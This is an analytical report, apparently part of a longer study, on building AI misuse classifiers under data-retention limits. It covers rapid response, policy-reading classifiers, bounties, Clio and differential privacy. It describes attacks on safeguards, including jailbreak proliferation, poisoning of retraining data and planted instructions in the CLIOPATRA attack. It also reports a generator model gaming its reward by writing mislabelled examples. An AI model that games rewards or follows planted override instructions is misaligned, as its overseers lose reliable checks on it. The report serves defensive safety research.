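Automated red-teaming could supply new attacks without using customer data, but Anthropic has used it inconsistently. Sharma and colleagues found that it improved their prototype classifier, but they left it out of the later chemical weapons version. It also produced supposedly harmless examples so close to the forbidden categories that they made the training data noisier. The researchers recommend checking that each attack draws a harmful answer from a model without refusal training. By the time of Fable 5.1, Anthropic was again adding automatically generated attacks to its cyber classifiers' training data.

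A generator can also learn to exploit its reward. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained a small classifier on labelled examples written by a larger model. They used reinforcement learning to reward the larger model according to the classifier's loss, on the theory that the classifier would learn most from the examples that were hardest for it to classify.

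Rewarding the generator for the classifier's loss favours mislabelled prompts over ambiguous ones. If the classifier gives an ambiguous prompt a score of 0.5, its loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.7. If the generator writes a clearly harmless prompt and labels it harmful, the classifier gives it a score of perhaps 0.01, and its loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. The generator therefore gets more than six times the reward for the mislabelled prompt, and it began to write safe text labelled unsafe and unsafe text labelled safe.

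Ilin and colleagues did better with a simpler method. They discarded the 20% of examples with the highest loss, as probable errors, and trained the generator on the remaining hard ones. The generator then wrote 10,000 new examples, and training on them raised the classifier's F1 by two to four points on three of four tests. On the fourth, ToxicChat, F1 fell from 0.686 to 0.572 while AUPRC rose from 0.737 to 0.783. The classifier had become better at ranking real users' prompts but worse at classifying them at its existing threshold, so a provider would have had to reset the threshold to benefit.

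Checkervarty tested automated red-teaming more fairly, with four attackers and ten rounds for each of three concepts. Starting from 50 generated examples, red-teaming raised the AUC by 0.12 for the instruction probe, by 0.05 for the high-stakes probe and by less than 0.01 for the harm probe. For all three concepts, the final AUC was no higher than with the best set of examples a generator had written from a general or detailed prompt.

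Synthetic data can prepare a classifier for a known type of attack. Choi and colleagues added 270 machine-generated jailbreaks about finance, medicine and law to a classifier's training data, and the retrained version outperformed every other classifier they tested. But the test included attacks from the same tool that had generated those 270 examples. It is less clear whether such training helps against new techniques. When Anthropic trained its main model on successful attacks, the improvement did not reliably generalise, for example from text to code.

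### What a generator can't know

A constitution produces examples only for the harms its writers thought of. Sangfor learned from a bank that its rules missed gambling requests. If nobody at the company had expected such requests, generating more examples under the existing rules would not have produced one. Augmentation has the same limit, because it applies only the disguises someone has listed. Once someone notices a gap, written rules have an advantage over logs, because the provider can add a category and generate thousands of examples at once, without waiting for enough people to be harmed.

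The real mix of harmless requests is harder to reproduce. A contractor can invent a plausible chemistry question, but doesn't know how many of a provider's users are chemists, what files they attach or how their coding agents phrase requests. In a random sample of 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges, Sharma and colleagues found that inputs averaged about 19,000 tokens. As the Gemini probes showed, a classifier trained on short prompts can make many more mistakes on long ones. A false positive rate of 0.1% on invented requests may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate on real ones.

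Generated data also cannot realistically test a classifier trained on it. Synthetic sessions did not reveal the weakness of Alfano and colleagues' probe, which was trained only on synthetic data. Human red-teaming is a better test because people adapt, but red-teamers attack a known set of questions under known rules. A real attacker may want something outside that set, or may need only one of the eight answers.

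### Where real traffic still came in

Although Anthropic kept customer conversations out of the harmless pool, it relied on real conversations at nearly every later step. Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds with WildChat, allowing at most 0.5 percentage points more false positives on its longer conversations and a 5% false positive rate on its single questions. They also allowed at most 5 extra points on OR-Bench, a collection of prompts that tests for needless refusals. They measured the 0.38-point increase in refusals on Claude.ai traffic, and used typical lengths from the same traffic to estimate computing overhead. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues again used both WildChat and live traffic.

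These steps require much less from customers than training does, because a provider can count refusals from scores alone. Reducing those refusals requires more information than scores. Sharma and colleagues found in early experiments that they could cut false alarms by looking at what a classifier wrongly refused, adding those topics to the rules for harmless content, and retraining. Under zero data retention, a provider could see the refusal rate rise after an update but might not know which rule to add until customers complained.

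## How far can a few real examples or a written policy go?

A provider that can't keep an archive of abuse may still obtain one confirmed attack, or at least be able to write down what it wants to forbid. In rapid response, a language model turns the attack into hundreds of similar training examples, and the provider retrains its classifier on them. A policy-reading classifier reads the written rules each time it judges a request.

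### One attack turned into a thousand

No defence had stopped every jailbreak, so Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed that providers get better at fast repairs. Their most successful method has four steps:

1. Someone observes a jailbreak that got through.
2. A language model summarises how the jailbreak works, then writes a new prompt that uses the same approach to ask for something else harmful. It makes 1,000 such attempts for each kind of jailbreak, a step called proliferation.
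3. The provider retrains its input classifier on the observed jailbreak, the generated ones and an equal number of harmless prompts.
4. It resets the threshold so that the system refuses about as often as before.

Peng and colleagues tested this method and four that need fewer resources on six known kinds of jailbreak, with an open classifier guarding three language models. They gave each defence one example of each kind. They then attacked again with the same six kinds of jailbreak and with altered versions that an attacker might try after a repair.

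| Defence | What it does with the examples | Same methods | Altered methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Learns from them | Attack success fell by 99.6% | Attack success fell by 93.6% |
| Text patterns | A model writes search patterns that match them | Fell more than 15-fold | Clearly weaker |
| Embeddings | A simple classifier learns from numerical summaries of them | Fell | Clearly weaker |
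| Examples in the prompt | The existing classifier sees the five most similar ones | Fell | Slightly weaker |
| Added reminder | A model writes a warning to append to the user's prompt | Fell | Sometimes better |

When the researchers retrained the classifier on the observed jailbreaks alone, repeated to fill the training set, about 12% of attacks still succeeded across both tests, compared with about 1.3% when they used all the generated examples. A more capable generator also helped, though less consistently. Some generated prompts were of little use because they copied the jailbreak's disguise without a clearly harmful request.

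The 93.6% figure comes from attacks that were variants of the six methods the classifier had been trained on, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a seventh. The false alarm test was also easy. All five defences made the system refuse more of the harmless WildChat conversations, and the retrained classifier caused the smallest increase. But that classifier had trained on WildChat prompts, and the researchers used a version of WildChat filtered to remove inappropriate content. Requests from penetration testers or toxicologists would have been a harder test, as would the harmless role-play that Sangfor's classifier often flagged.

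### Who uses it, and what researchers have found since

Anthropic adopted rapid response when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists proliferation as one of the techniques and sets a target of reinforcing the classifiers "within days to weeks", depending on the threat. The June 2026 repair of Fable 5's classifier met that target but caused more false alarms, which the fourth step is meant to prevent. A provider in a hurry will often have to choose between a faster repair and fewer false alarms.

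*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed a similar approach in which AI agents do the work. It also shows that attackers can plant reports that corrupt the retraining. With 1% of the training data corrupted, the classifier flagged up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless request, or missed up to 96% of specially prepared jailbreaks. Rapid response is fast partly because it leaves people out, but these attacks are a reason to have someone read the generated examples and to test each new classifier on varied harmless traffic before release.

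Sangfor's experience on customer traffic gives less support to the idea that one example is enough, since each of its updates started from at least 30 confirmed cases. A bank's gambling requests vary more than the output of one attack tool, and a generator given only one case has no information about how the others differ.

### Classifiers that read the rules

An ordinary classifier learns the rules from labelled examples rather than from the written policy, so when the rules change, as Anthropic's biology rules did in August 2026, the provider needs new training data and must retrain the classifier.

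In October 2025, OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes a written policy and a piece of content, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A developer can change the rule by editing the policy, and the model applies the new version to the next request. OpenAI built the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. This training used labelled examples to teach the model how to apply a policy, so it can also apply policies it has never seen.

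The next table gives the results from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). The first column is for a test in which the model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it got every one right. The other two columns are F1 scores out of 100.

| Model | Every policy right | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
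|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, before safety training | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |

The scores in the first column understate how accurate the models are on individual policies. With ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right 93% of the time on each would get all ten right in about 48% of cases. The ToxicChat column allows a rough comparison with a trained classifier, because the Roblox classifier described earlier scored 79.1 there after training on about 384,000 examples. OpenAI's models matched that score with a short handwritten prompt. The two teams may have run the test differently, so a one-point gap isn't meaningful, but this is a strong result for a method that needed no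 examples of abuse.

OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and says that training one may be worth the time for more complex risks. It prefers gpt-oss-safeguard when a harm is new or changing, when the subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, when a developer has too few examples, or when good labels matter more than speed. These conditions fit a cold start better than they fit the mature weapons and hacking classifiers, which guard against complex risks and have to answer quickly.

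The other reason is computing power, since safety reasoning used up to 16% of OpenAI's total in some recent launches. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first to flag anything on either topic, and Safety Reasoner checks only what they flag. Sometimes Safety Reasoner runs in the background when the user already has the answer. It doesn't receive anything the fast classifiers miss, so a provider still needs some data to train them.

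*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) found a trade-off between accuracy and speed when models judged whether AI agents had followed written policies. Open models with 70 billion parameters or more were over 88% accurate but took 200 to 360 milliseconds per case. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were faster but only 61% to 69% accurate. A 4-billion-parameter model trained for the task had strong accuracy and was much faster than the large models.

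### Where written rules get hard

Real policies have many exceptions. For example, Fable 5.1 may search for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well models apply such policies. They wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations and asked models to list every rule the conversation broke, usually five to seven. The first policy had about 16 independent rules. The second added exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The third expressed similar rules in an invented framework with made-up concepts, so that what a model had learned about ordinary safety policies would not help. The table shows how often a model's list was exactly right.

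| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The fall from 38.6% to 2.0% is the result that should concern a provider. Most of it disappears when the model gets one rule at a time, along with any related rules, so the model can handle an exception but often fails to when given all 29 rules at once. Splitting up the policy requires about 29 runs per conversation instead of one. Three competing policy-reading models were also tested one rule at a time, and all did worse than either of OpenAI's models.

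Most providers don't need an exact list of the broken rules, since one is enough to block a request. Models also wrote and labelled the test. Human experts agreed with over 90% of the labels they checked, so some of the "errors" are probably mistakes in the answer key. Frontier models released since June would probably score higher. But the typical mistake with exceptions matters for misuse. Models applied an exception because a phrase seemed to trigger it, and ignored the context that ruled it out. An attacker could exploit this by claiming to be a licensed researcher.

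A classifier that follows written instructions may also follow instructions hidden in the text it is judging. OpenAI tested its models as chatbots, using user messages meant to override the developer's instructions. The larger model kept following the developer's instructions in 72.8% of cases and the smaller one in 51.2%, both lower rates than before their safety training. OpenAI doesn't recommend using these models as chatbots, and the test didn't measure classification, but an attacker can put the same kind of message in text sent to a classifier.

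A policy is quick to edit, but checking whether an edit helped takes longer because it requires labelled examples of both attacks and legitimate requests. A sentence added to block a new attack can also block legitimate questions from many students. Because the model returns a verdict without a score, developers can't reduce false alarms by raising a threshold. They have to reword the policy and test it again.

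### Where real examples can still come from

Bug bounties give the clearest permission to keep attack data. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of questions about biological threats. Participants attack a free copy of the model with the current classifiers in place, and agree that Anthropic may store, use and share whatever they submit indefinitely. No customer is involved, and the 30-day retention limit does not apply. The submissions are also easy to label, because Anthropic set the questions and knows what each participant was trying to get.

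A bounty can produce a lot of text from very few successful methods. In a public challenge in February 2025, 339 people had more than 300,000 exchanges with Claude, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak. A handful of working methods is plenty for rapid response, but bounties turn up fewer of them as classifiers improve. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic ran an external bounty for over 1,000 hours without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in brief initial testing, so a bounty that finds no universal jailbreak doesn't show that none exists.

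Anyone can also report a jailbreak outside the bounty. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks for "enough detail for us to replicate the issue", which helps a provider that has no copy of the original conversation. Some reports turn out to be wrong. Kovacs described a case in SecurityWeek in which a researcher publicly claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It then reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous content past the safeguards. Without stored traffic, Anthropic could have checked the researcher's examples but not looked for other people using the same method.

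Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. This monitoring can reveal a jailbreak before it appears in any report, but a forum post shows only how the jailbreak works, not what people use it for or how often.

### User reports

Online services have relied on user reports for much longer. For *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, Pfefferkorn (2022) surveyed 13 people at 11 companies and organisations, including those behind WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and Wikidata. All 13 services used reports from users or outsiders. Respondents were asked which of three techniques was most useful for each of 12 kinds of abuse. They put user reports first for nine, including harassment, hate speech and self-harm, and automated scanning of content first only for images of child sexual abuse. Even among the nine services that scanned content, reports came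 first for seven kinds.

That is encouraging for a provider that can't read its traffic, but the survey is small and dates from 2021, before ChatGPT. Several margins were only one vote, most respondents worked at large American companies, and the question didn't define "most useful". Pfefferkorn also points to other companies whose figures seem to contradict the result. Pinterest, for example, credited automated systems with about two thirds of the posts it removed for hate speech in late 2020.

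The bigger problem is that the survey covers services where people interact with each other, but an attacker is usually alone with the model. The victim may never learn that a model was involved. User reports should therefore work best where other people see the model's output, such as in group chats or on social media, and worst for weapons research or malware development.

Reports also need sorting. When Twitter let users in three countries report misinformation, only about 10% of the reports were actionable. Of the 12 services that took reports inside the app, 11 had a menu option for spam but only eight had one for child sexual abuse images. Users of one service kept reporting a kind of abuse that its menu didn't list. Such reports are a nuisance to sort, but they are valuable to a classifier team because they can reveal a harm that nobody had written a rule for.

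### Customers and competitors

A business customer can see conversations that the provider can't. Under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI lets customers share a flagged case to appeal or to support an investigation into verified abuse. A company whose account was stolen wants help finding the thief, but one whose own employee was responsible may prefer to deal with it privately, in which case the provider never receives the best example. Anthropic's arrangement, which sends flags to the customer's own security staff, also depends on customers' willingness to share.

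Companies could also warn each other about new jailbreaks, which would give the others a head start, and a few examples are much easier to share than a log. The Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5 shows that this can happen, but it's less clear that it happens routinely. Anthropic helped found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but describes the group's work as safety research, standards and evaluations, and doesn't mention a shared pool of attacks.

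Companies would first need a common way to rate how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic has drafted one for cybersecurity with several partner companies. According to SecurityBrief UK, the scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and accounts for how much capability a jailbreak unlocks and how broadly. It would help a company decide which reports need immediate action.

### What a late first report costs

Rapid response can't begin until the provider learns of an attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the provider can recognise a jailbroken answer after sending it. Under ZDR, the answer isn't kept, so unless an automated check catches the attack at the time, the provider has to wait for someone to report it.

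Suppose attackers succeed with a new jailbreak 10 times in its first week. The first report arrives after D weeks, and the repair takes another R weeks. If use stays level, the attackers succeed 10(D + R) times before the repair. If the jailbreak spreads and use doubles every week, the total is

10 × (2^(D + R) − 1)

With a repair time of one week, this gives:

| First report | Successes if use stays level | Successes if use doubles weekly |
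|---|---|---|
| After 1 week | 20 | 30 |
| After 4 weeks | 50 | 310 |
| After 8 weeks | 90 | 5,110 |

Noticing the attack a week sooner helps as much as finishing the repair a week sooner, but providers have much more control over the repair. In the middle row, a three-week repair would raise the total for a spreading jailbreak from 310 to 1,270. A classifier that reads a written policy might cut the repair time to almost nothing and the total to 150, if adding a sentence to the policy is enough to stop the attack.

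Even a good repair can't make up for a late start. In the last row, the attackers would have succeeded 5,120 times in week ten. If they all switch to altered versions and the new classifier stops 93.6% of those, about 330 still get through that week, more than in all five weeks of the middle row.

The delay before a jailbreak is first reported depends on who uses it. If each use has a chance p of leading to a report, the first report takes 1/p uses on average. Say p is 1 in 50 for a method posted on a public forum and 1 in 5,000 for one kept within a small group. If attackers use each method 1,000 times, the provider can expect 20 reports of the public method and 0.2 of the private one. Half of the misuse is almost absent from the reports. Proliferation can turn the 20 reports into 20,000 training examples, but all of them will be variations on the public method.

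How much the delay matters depends on the harm. Peng and colleagues warn against relying on rapid response alone where a single answer can cause great damage. For biological weapons, Anthropic's experts thought most of the danger came from help with long projects that require repeated conversations, so a repair after a week or two could still interrupt an attacker. But a cyberattacker may need only one working exploit, and may already have used it by the time of the first report.

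## Can a classifier learn from traffic that nobody at the provider reads?

Bounties and reports reveal only the attacks that somebody notices. Other attacks pass through the provider's servers with ordinary traffic, and software could learn from all of it without any employee reading it. A provider can mask personal data, have a model summarise groups of conversations, train the classifier where the data is stored (federated learning), or add noise that hides each person's contribution (differential privacy). Only differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about one person, but that limit also makes it hard to learn from an attack that only one person has tried.

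### Masking personal data

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open model that finds personal data in text. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version in its own work. The model labels every token in a single pass. Its eight categories include names, addresses, account numbers and passwords, and each label also records whether the token begins, continues or ends an item. A second step picks the most likely sequence of labels in which every item has a proper beginning and end, which helps the filter mask a whole name instead of half of it. Other software then replaces each item with the name of its category.

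On one synthetic benchmark, the filter found 98% of the personal data, and 94% of what it marked was personal data. If its errors are independent, a conversation with 20 personal details would still have a 33% chance of keeping at least one of them (1 − 0.98²⁰).

The filter does worse on other kinds of text. Uppala (2026) tested it on 32 benchmarks in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*. On synthetic medical consultations, it found 82% of the personal data, but only 32% of what it marked was personal. Uppala counts an item as found only if the filter gets its exact boundaries, so the filter probably masked parts of some items counted as missed. For names in Ukrainian and Persian text, the F1 score was below 0.05, though English text of the same kind also scored only 0.40.

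OpenAI raised F1 from 54% to 96% on one specialised test by training on a small amount of additional data. But to get such data from its own traffic, a provider needs somebody to read real conversations, which it wanted to avoid, and mark the personal details in them.

Masking too much also causes problems. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) warns that the filter can mistake hashes and sample passwords for real secrets, and that excess masking can remove context a reviewer needs. Misuse classifiers depend on that context. If the filter masks the address in a request to scan a server for weaknesses, nobody can tell whether the server belongs to the user's own test network or to a hospital.

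Even perfect masking would leave clues to who wrote a text. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) reports that a language model could infer sensitive demographic traits from conversational style after the researchers had removed names and explicit disclosures. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), an AI agent received ChatGPT logs without names, email addresses or file paths. It combined the user's rough location, role, research topic and career dates with public records, and correctly named the user. The researchers could confirm the answer because the logs came from their own group of at most 12 people. This single success doesn't show how often such attacks work, but Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested re-identification at scale in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Their agent identified users of the forum Hacker News,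 and people whom Claude had interviewed for Anthropic, with high precision.

A filter can't simply remove these clues as well, because what a person is working on, and in what setting, often distinguishes a penetration tester from an attacker. Masked conversations are safer to store and label than raw ones, but they aren't anonymous.

### Summaries of many conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that lets Anthropic study conversations in bulk. It works in five steps:

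1. A small model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wants done, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns the answers into lists of numbers and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. The system drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model sees a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description.
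5. A model checks the descriptions and removes clusters that reveal anything private.

Clio put 94% of almost 20,000 synthetic conversations with known topics in the right category. In 2024, the researchers estimated that running it cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

Anthropic also used Clio to look for errors in its safety classifiers. Claude gave each conversation in a random sample a concern score from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, and the clusters where they disagreed helped the researchers find errors. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they had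 flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of requests for "unconstrained" role-play with sensitive themes.

Some conversations in the cluster may have been harmless, so the 31% isn't a measure of recall. The researchers also treated Claude's scores as the truth. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) later warned that Claude will find a problem in every conversation if the question asks for one in each. Claude's cluster descriptions also tend to "assume the worst". A safety team that accepted them without checking could spend time investigating misses that never happened.

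A cluster description can show which rule a classifier lacks, even though it is not itself a training example. A provider that learns its classifier overlooks translations can write a rule for them and generate examples. Sangfor's gap on gambling might have appeared as a cluster before the bank complained, if enough people had been asking. The false alarms on job applications may come from the personal details in a CV. Masking those details might prevent the false alarms, but it would also hide the evidence in a request to track somebody down.

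Clio is much less useful for rare misuse. It groups conversations by similarity, so a single request for help with a nerve agent would probably join a large chemistry cluster and not show up in the cluster's description. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can't be relied on to find an isolated case of extreme misuse. It also leaves out certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero data retention.

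When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it doesn't apply the minimum cluster sizes or the final privacy check, and authorised staff can link the results to accounts and review flagged conversations. Anthropic used Clio this way to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines. Used like this, Clio selects conversations for a few people to read, so it isn't a way to learn from traffic that nobody reads.

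In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups use the stricter research version of the tool, now renamed Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), its Safeguards team receives the aggregated data on any violations these studies find. Anthropic did not show the researchers descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards, so some clusters evidently do capture jailbreak methods. The company admits that mistakes are hard to catch when no one can read the underlying conversations. Some questions that had worked on the public WildChat data produced misleading categories on real traffic.

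### Can the summaries leak?

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a copy of Clio that the researchers ran themselves. The attacker knows a little about a target, such as their age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn their illness. The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's, so that the planted conversations join the same cluster and push it over the minimum size. The planted text also includes instructions for the model that writes the cluster's description to include the medical details.

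The researchers hid 100 synthetic medical conversations, one at a time, among 1,000 real ones. With Claude models running the system, the attacker identified the right illness for 39% of the targets, compared with 22% for a guess based only on what the attacker already knew. In a cautious version, the attacker answered only when the illness appeared in a matching description, and all 17 answers were correct. Among 100,000 conversations, it still succeeded for two targets (2%), although the attacker knew five symptoms in that test. Across all the models tested, 163 descriptions gave away an illness, and Clio's privacy check rejected none of them.

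Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but impractical. It reveals the period a study covers only afterwards, samples conversations at random and has staff review every description before release. Random sampling is a strong defence. If a study took one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would have to plant about 49,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample, and the target's conversation would have only a one-in-1,000 chance of being included. A privacy team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published clusters and failed, but it worked only from finished descriptions and planted no conversations, so its audit didn't test this attack.

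### Federated learning

In federated learning, the classifier travels to the data. The server sends the current classifier, with parameters θ, to each participant, which might be a phone or a company. Participant k trains it on its own n_k labelled examples and returns only the change in the parameters, Δ_k. The server then averages the changes, giving more weight to participants with more examples:

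θ_new = θ + Σ (n_k / n) Δ_k

where n is the total number of examples. The server repeats this for many rounds and never receives any text.

Google uses federated learning in Gboard, its phone keyboard. In *Synthetic and federated*, Xu and Zhang (2025) report that combining it with privacy-preserving synthetic data can improve both small and large language models there. The keyboard gets its labels automatically from the next word the user types, but a misuse classifier needs someone to judge each conversation, and an attacker can hardly be trusted to supply accurate labels. The method therefore suits companies whose security staff already review flags. Ten banks, for example, could each train on their own confirmed cases and share only the resulting changes to the model. Anthropic would first have to change its current terms for logs that customers hold, which rule out training classifiers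 on that data.

The changes themselves can reveal the data. Take a linear probe, which computes a score p = σ(w·x + b) from the activations x, and suppose a participant trains it for one step on one conversation with label y. The gradients of the cross-entropy loss are

∂L/∂w = (p − y) x  and  ∂L/∂b = p − y

Dividing the first by the second gives x exactly. The server has never had access to the text, but it now has the main model's internal representation of it, which may reveal much of what the text was about.

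Secure aggregation reduces this risk. In its simplest form, one participant adds a random number r to its change and another subtracts the same r, so the server can read only the sum. That sum can still reveal something about an unusual example that only one participant had. To limit this, participants or the server have to add noise that doesn't cancel out.

### What differential privacy guarantees

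Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let M be a computation that includes some random noise. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small extra allowance. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, if a classifier has a 1% chance of learning some pattern without a given user's data, adding that data can raise the chance to at most about 2.7%. At ε = 8 the multiplier is nearly 3,000, so the formula no longer limits a 1% chance.

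A provider can use a private result in any way without weakening its privacy guarantee, as long as it doesn't go back to the original data. If it runs several private computations on the same data, their ε values add up.

### Counting unread conversations

Counts are the easiest thing to protect. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a system for Recorder, Google's transcription app. If users opt in, their phones encrypt and upload some of their transcripts. Only approved software can get the key, and it runs in hardware that Google's staff can't see inside. There, a small language model sorts the transcripts by topic, and the system releases only the totals, with noise added to give each user differential privacy at ε = 1. Outsiders can check that the hardware runs the published code, although the hardware has known weaknesses.

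The same design could help measure what a classifier misses without letting anyone read unflagged traffic. In the earlier example, the classifier missed 45 cases of misuse in a million requests. If each came from a different user and each user could add at most one to the total, the noise for ε = 1 would typically shift the count by only one or two. The model doing the counting would be a larger source of error, since a false positive rate of 0.1% would add about 1,000 harmless requests to the 45, and nobody would be allowed to read the requests to remove the mistakes.

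Finding topics that nobody has listed in advance is harder. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Clio with a formal privacy guarantee. The system adds noise when it chooses the cluster centres and when it counts the conversations in each cluster. A model then picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes each cluster's description from the most common keywords, without access to the conversations.

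The researchers tested the method on a public collection of chatbot conversations. The table gives the total ε, including the part used to build the keyword list, and the share of topics from a non-private summary that the private summary kept.

| Setting | Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | 90.7% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72.3% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46.1% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27.1% |
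| High privacy | 5 | 7.8% |

Between the second row and the last, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which topics had disappeared, but the size of the noise suggests that rare ones are the most likely to be lost. In the last row, the noise on each keyword count has a standard deviation of about 7, which would hide a keyword that came from three conversations but not one that came from 300.

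In return, Urania is harder to attack. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, tried to detect whether a particular conversation was in the data. Their AUC was 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against a non-private system, where 0.5 is guessing. Annamalai and colleagues ran a tougher test using planted conversations. With Claude models, the attacker's confident answers were all correct against Clio but only 48% correct against Urania, even at the very weak privacy setting of ε = 25. At ε = 50, 65% were correct.

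### Training on private data, or on private copies

A provider can also train a classifier with differential privacy. The standard method, DP-SGD, changes ordinary training in two ways. At each step it computes a gradient g_i for each example and shortens any that is longer than a limit C:

g_i ← g_i · min(1, C / ‖g_i‖)

It then sums the shortened gradients and adds random noise in proportion to the length limit, C, before updating the classifier. The limit keeps any single example from changing the classifier much, and the noise hides the small effect that remains.

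Google has used a less direct method for a safety classifier. *Protecting users with differentially private synthetic training data* (Kurakin and Ponomareva, 2024) describes taking a language model trained on public text and fine-tuning it on the sensitive texts with DP-SGD. The model then writes new texts that resemble the sensitive ones, and these become the training data. Google made a private synthetic copy of its unsafe content this way, then used the copy to train a classifier that checks the output of a language model on mobile phones.

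This example is the closest published match to what a misuse team needs, but Kurakin and Ponomareva give neither the ε nor the accuracy of that classifier. The classifier was also meant to detect inappropriate content in general, which is probably far more common than requests about weapons. So the example shows that the method is practical enough for a product, but not how much the privacy protection reduced accuracy.

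Their tests on ordinary text are more informative. They treated public film reviews, business reviews and news articles as sensitive. In many cases, a classifier trained on the private synthetic copy did better than one trained with DP-SGD on the originals, probably because the language model had already learned a lot from public text. The best copies came from adjusting about 20 million of the model's 8 billion parameters. Adjusting all of them required too much noise, and adjusting only 41,000 didn't let the model learn enough.

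Later work supports this. Google Research found on academic paper reviews that its newer method, CTCL, produced better classifiers than direct private training, especially when privacy protection was strong. Bie and Syed (2025), in *Generating synthetic data with differentially private LLM inference*, avoid fine-tuning by showing many sensitive examples to an off-the-shelf model in parallel and combining its responses in a way that hides each example. None of these tests involved abuse, where harmful examples are few and attackers keep changing them.

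A provider that must delete its logs after 30 days can keep a private copy for years, and its engineers can read the copy and correct its labels without weakening the guarantee. Making a new copy every month does weaken it. A user who appears in all 12 monthly copies at ε = 1 has a total ε of up to 12, which corresponds to a multiplier of more than 160,000. A provider that regularly needs fresh data has to accept either more noise in each copy or a guarantee that weakens with each new one.

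### Rare attacks, and who counts as one person

The 2.7% limit also applies to attackers. If one person invents a new jailbreak and nobody copies it, a classifier with a strong privacy guarantee must behave almost as if the jailbreak had never appeared in its training data. When many people use the same jailbreak, their combined effect can exceed the noise. For k people, the multiplier grows to e^(kε), so with ε = 1 and five people the formula no longer limits the probability of a 1% event. The classifier can then learn the pattern, but it isn't certain to. A pattern usually has to be common enough to stand out from the noise on thousands or millions of parameters during training.

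The "one person" that the guarantee covers can be defined as a single message, account or organisation. The table shows how many of these protected units are involved in an attack that people have used 1,000 times.

| Who used the attack | Messages | Accounts | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 accounts at one company that resells access | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
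| 1,000 accounts at 200 companies | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |

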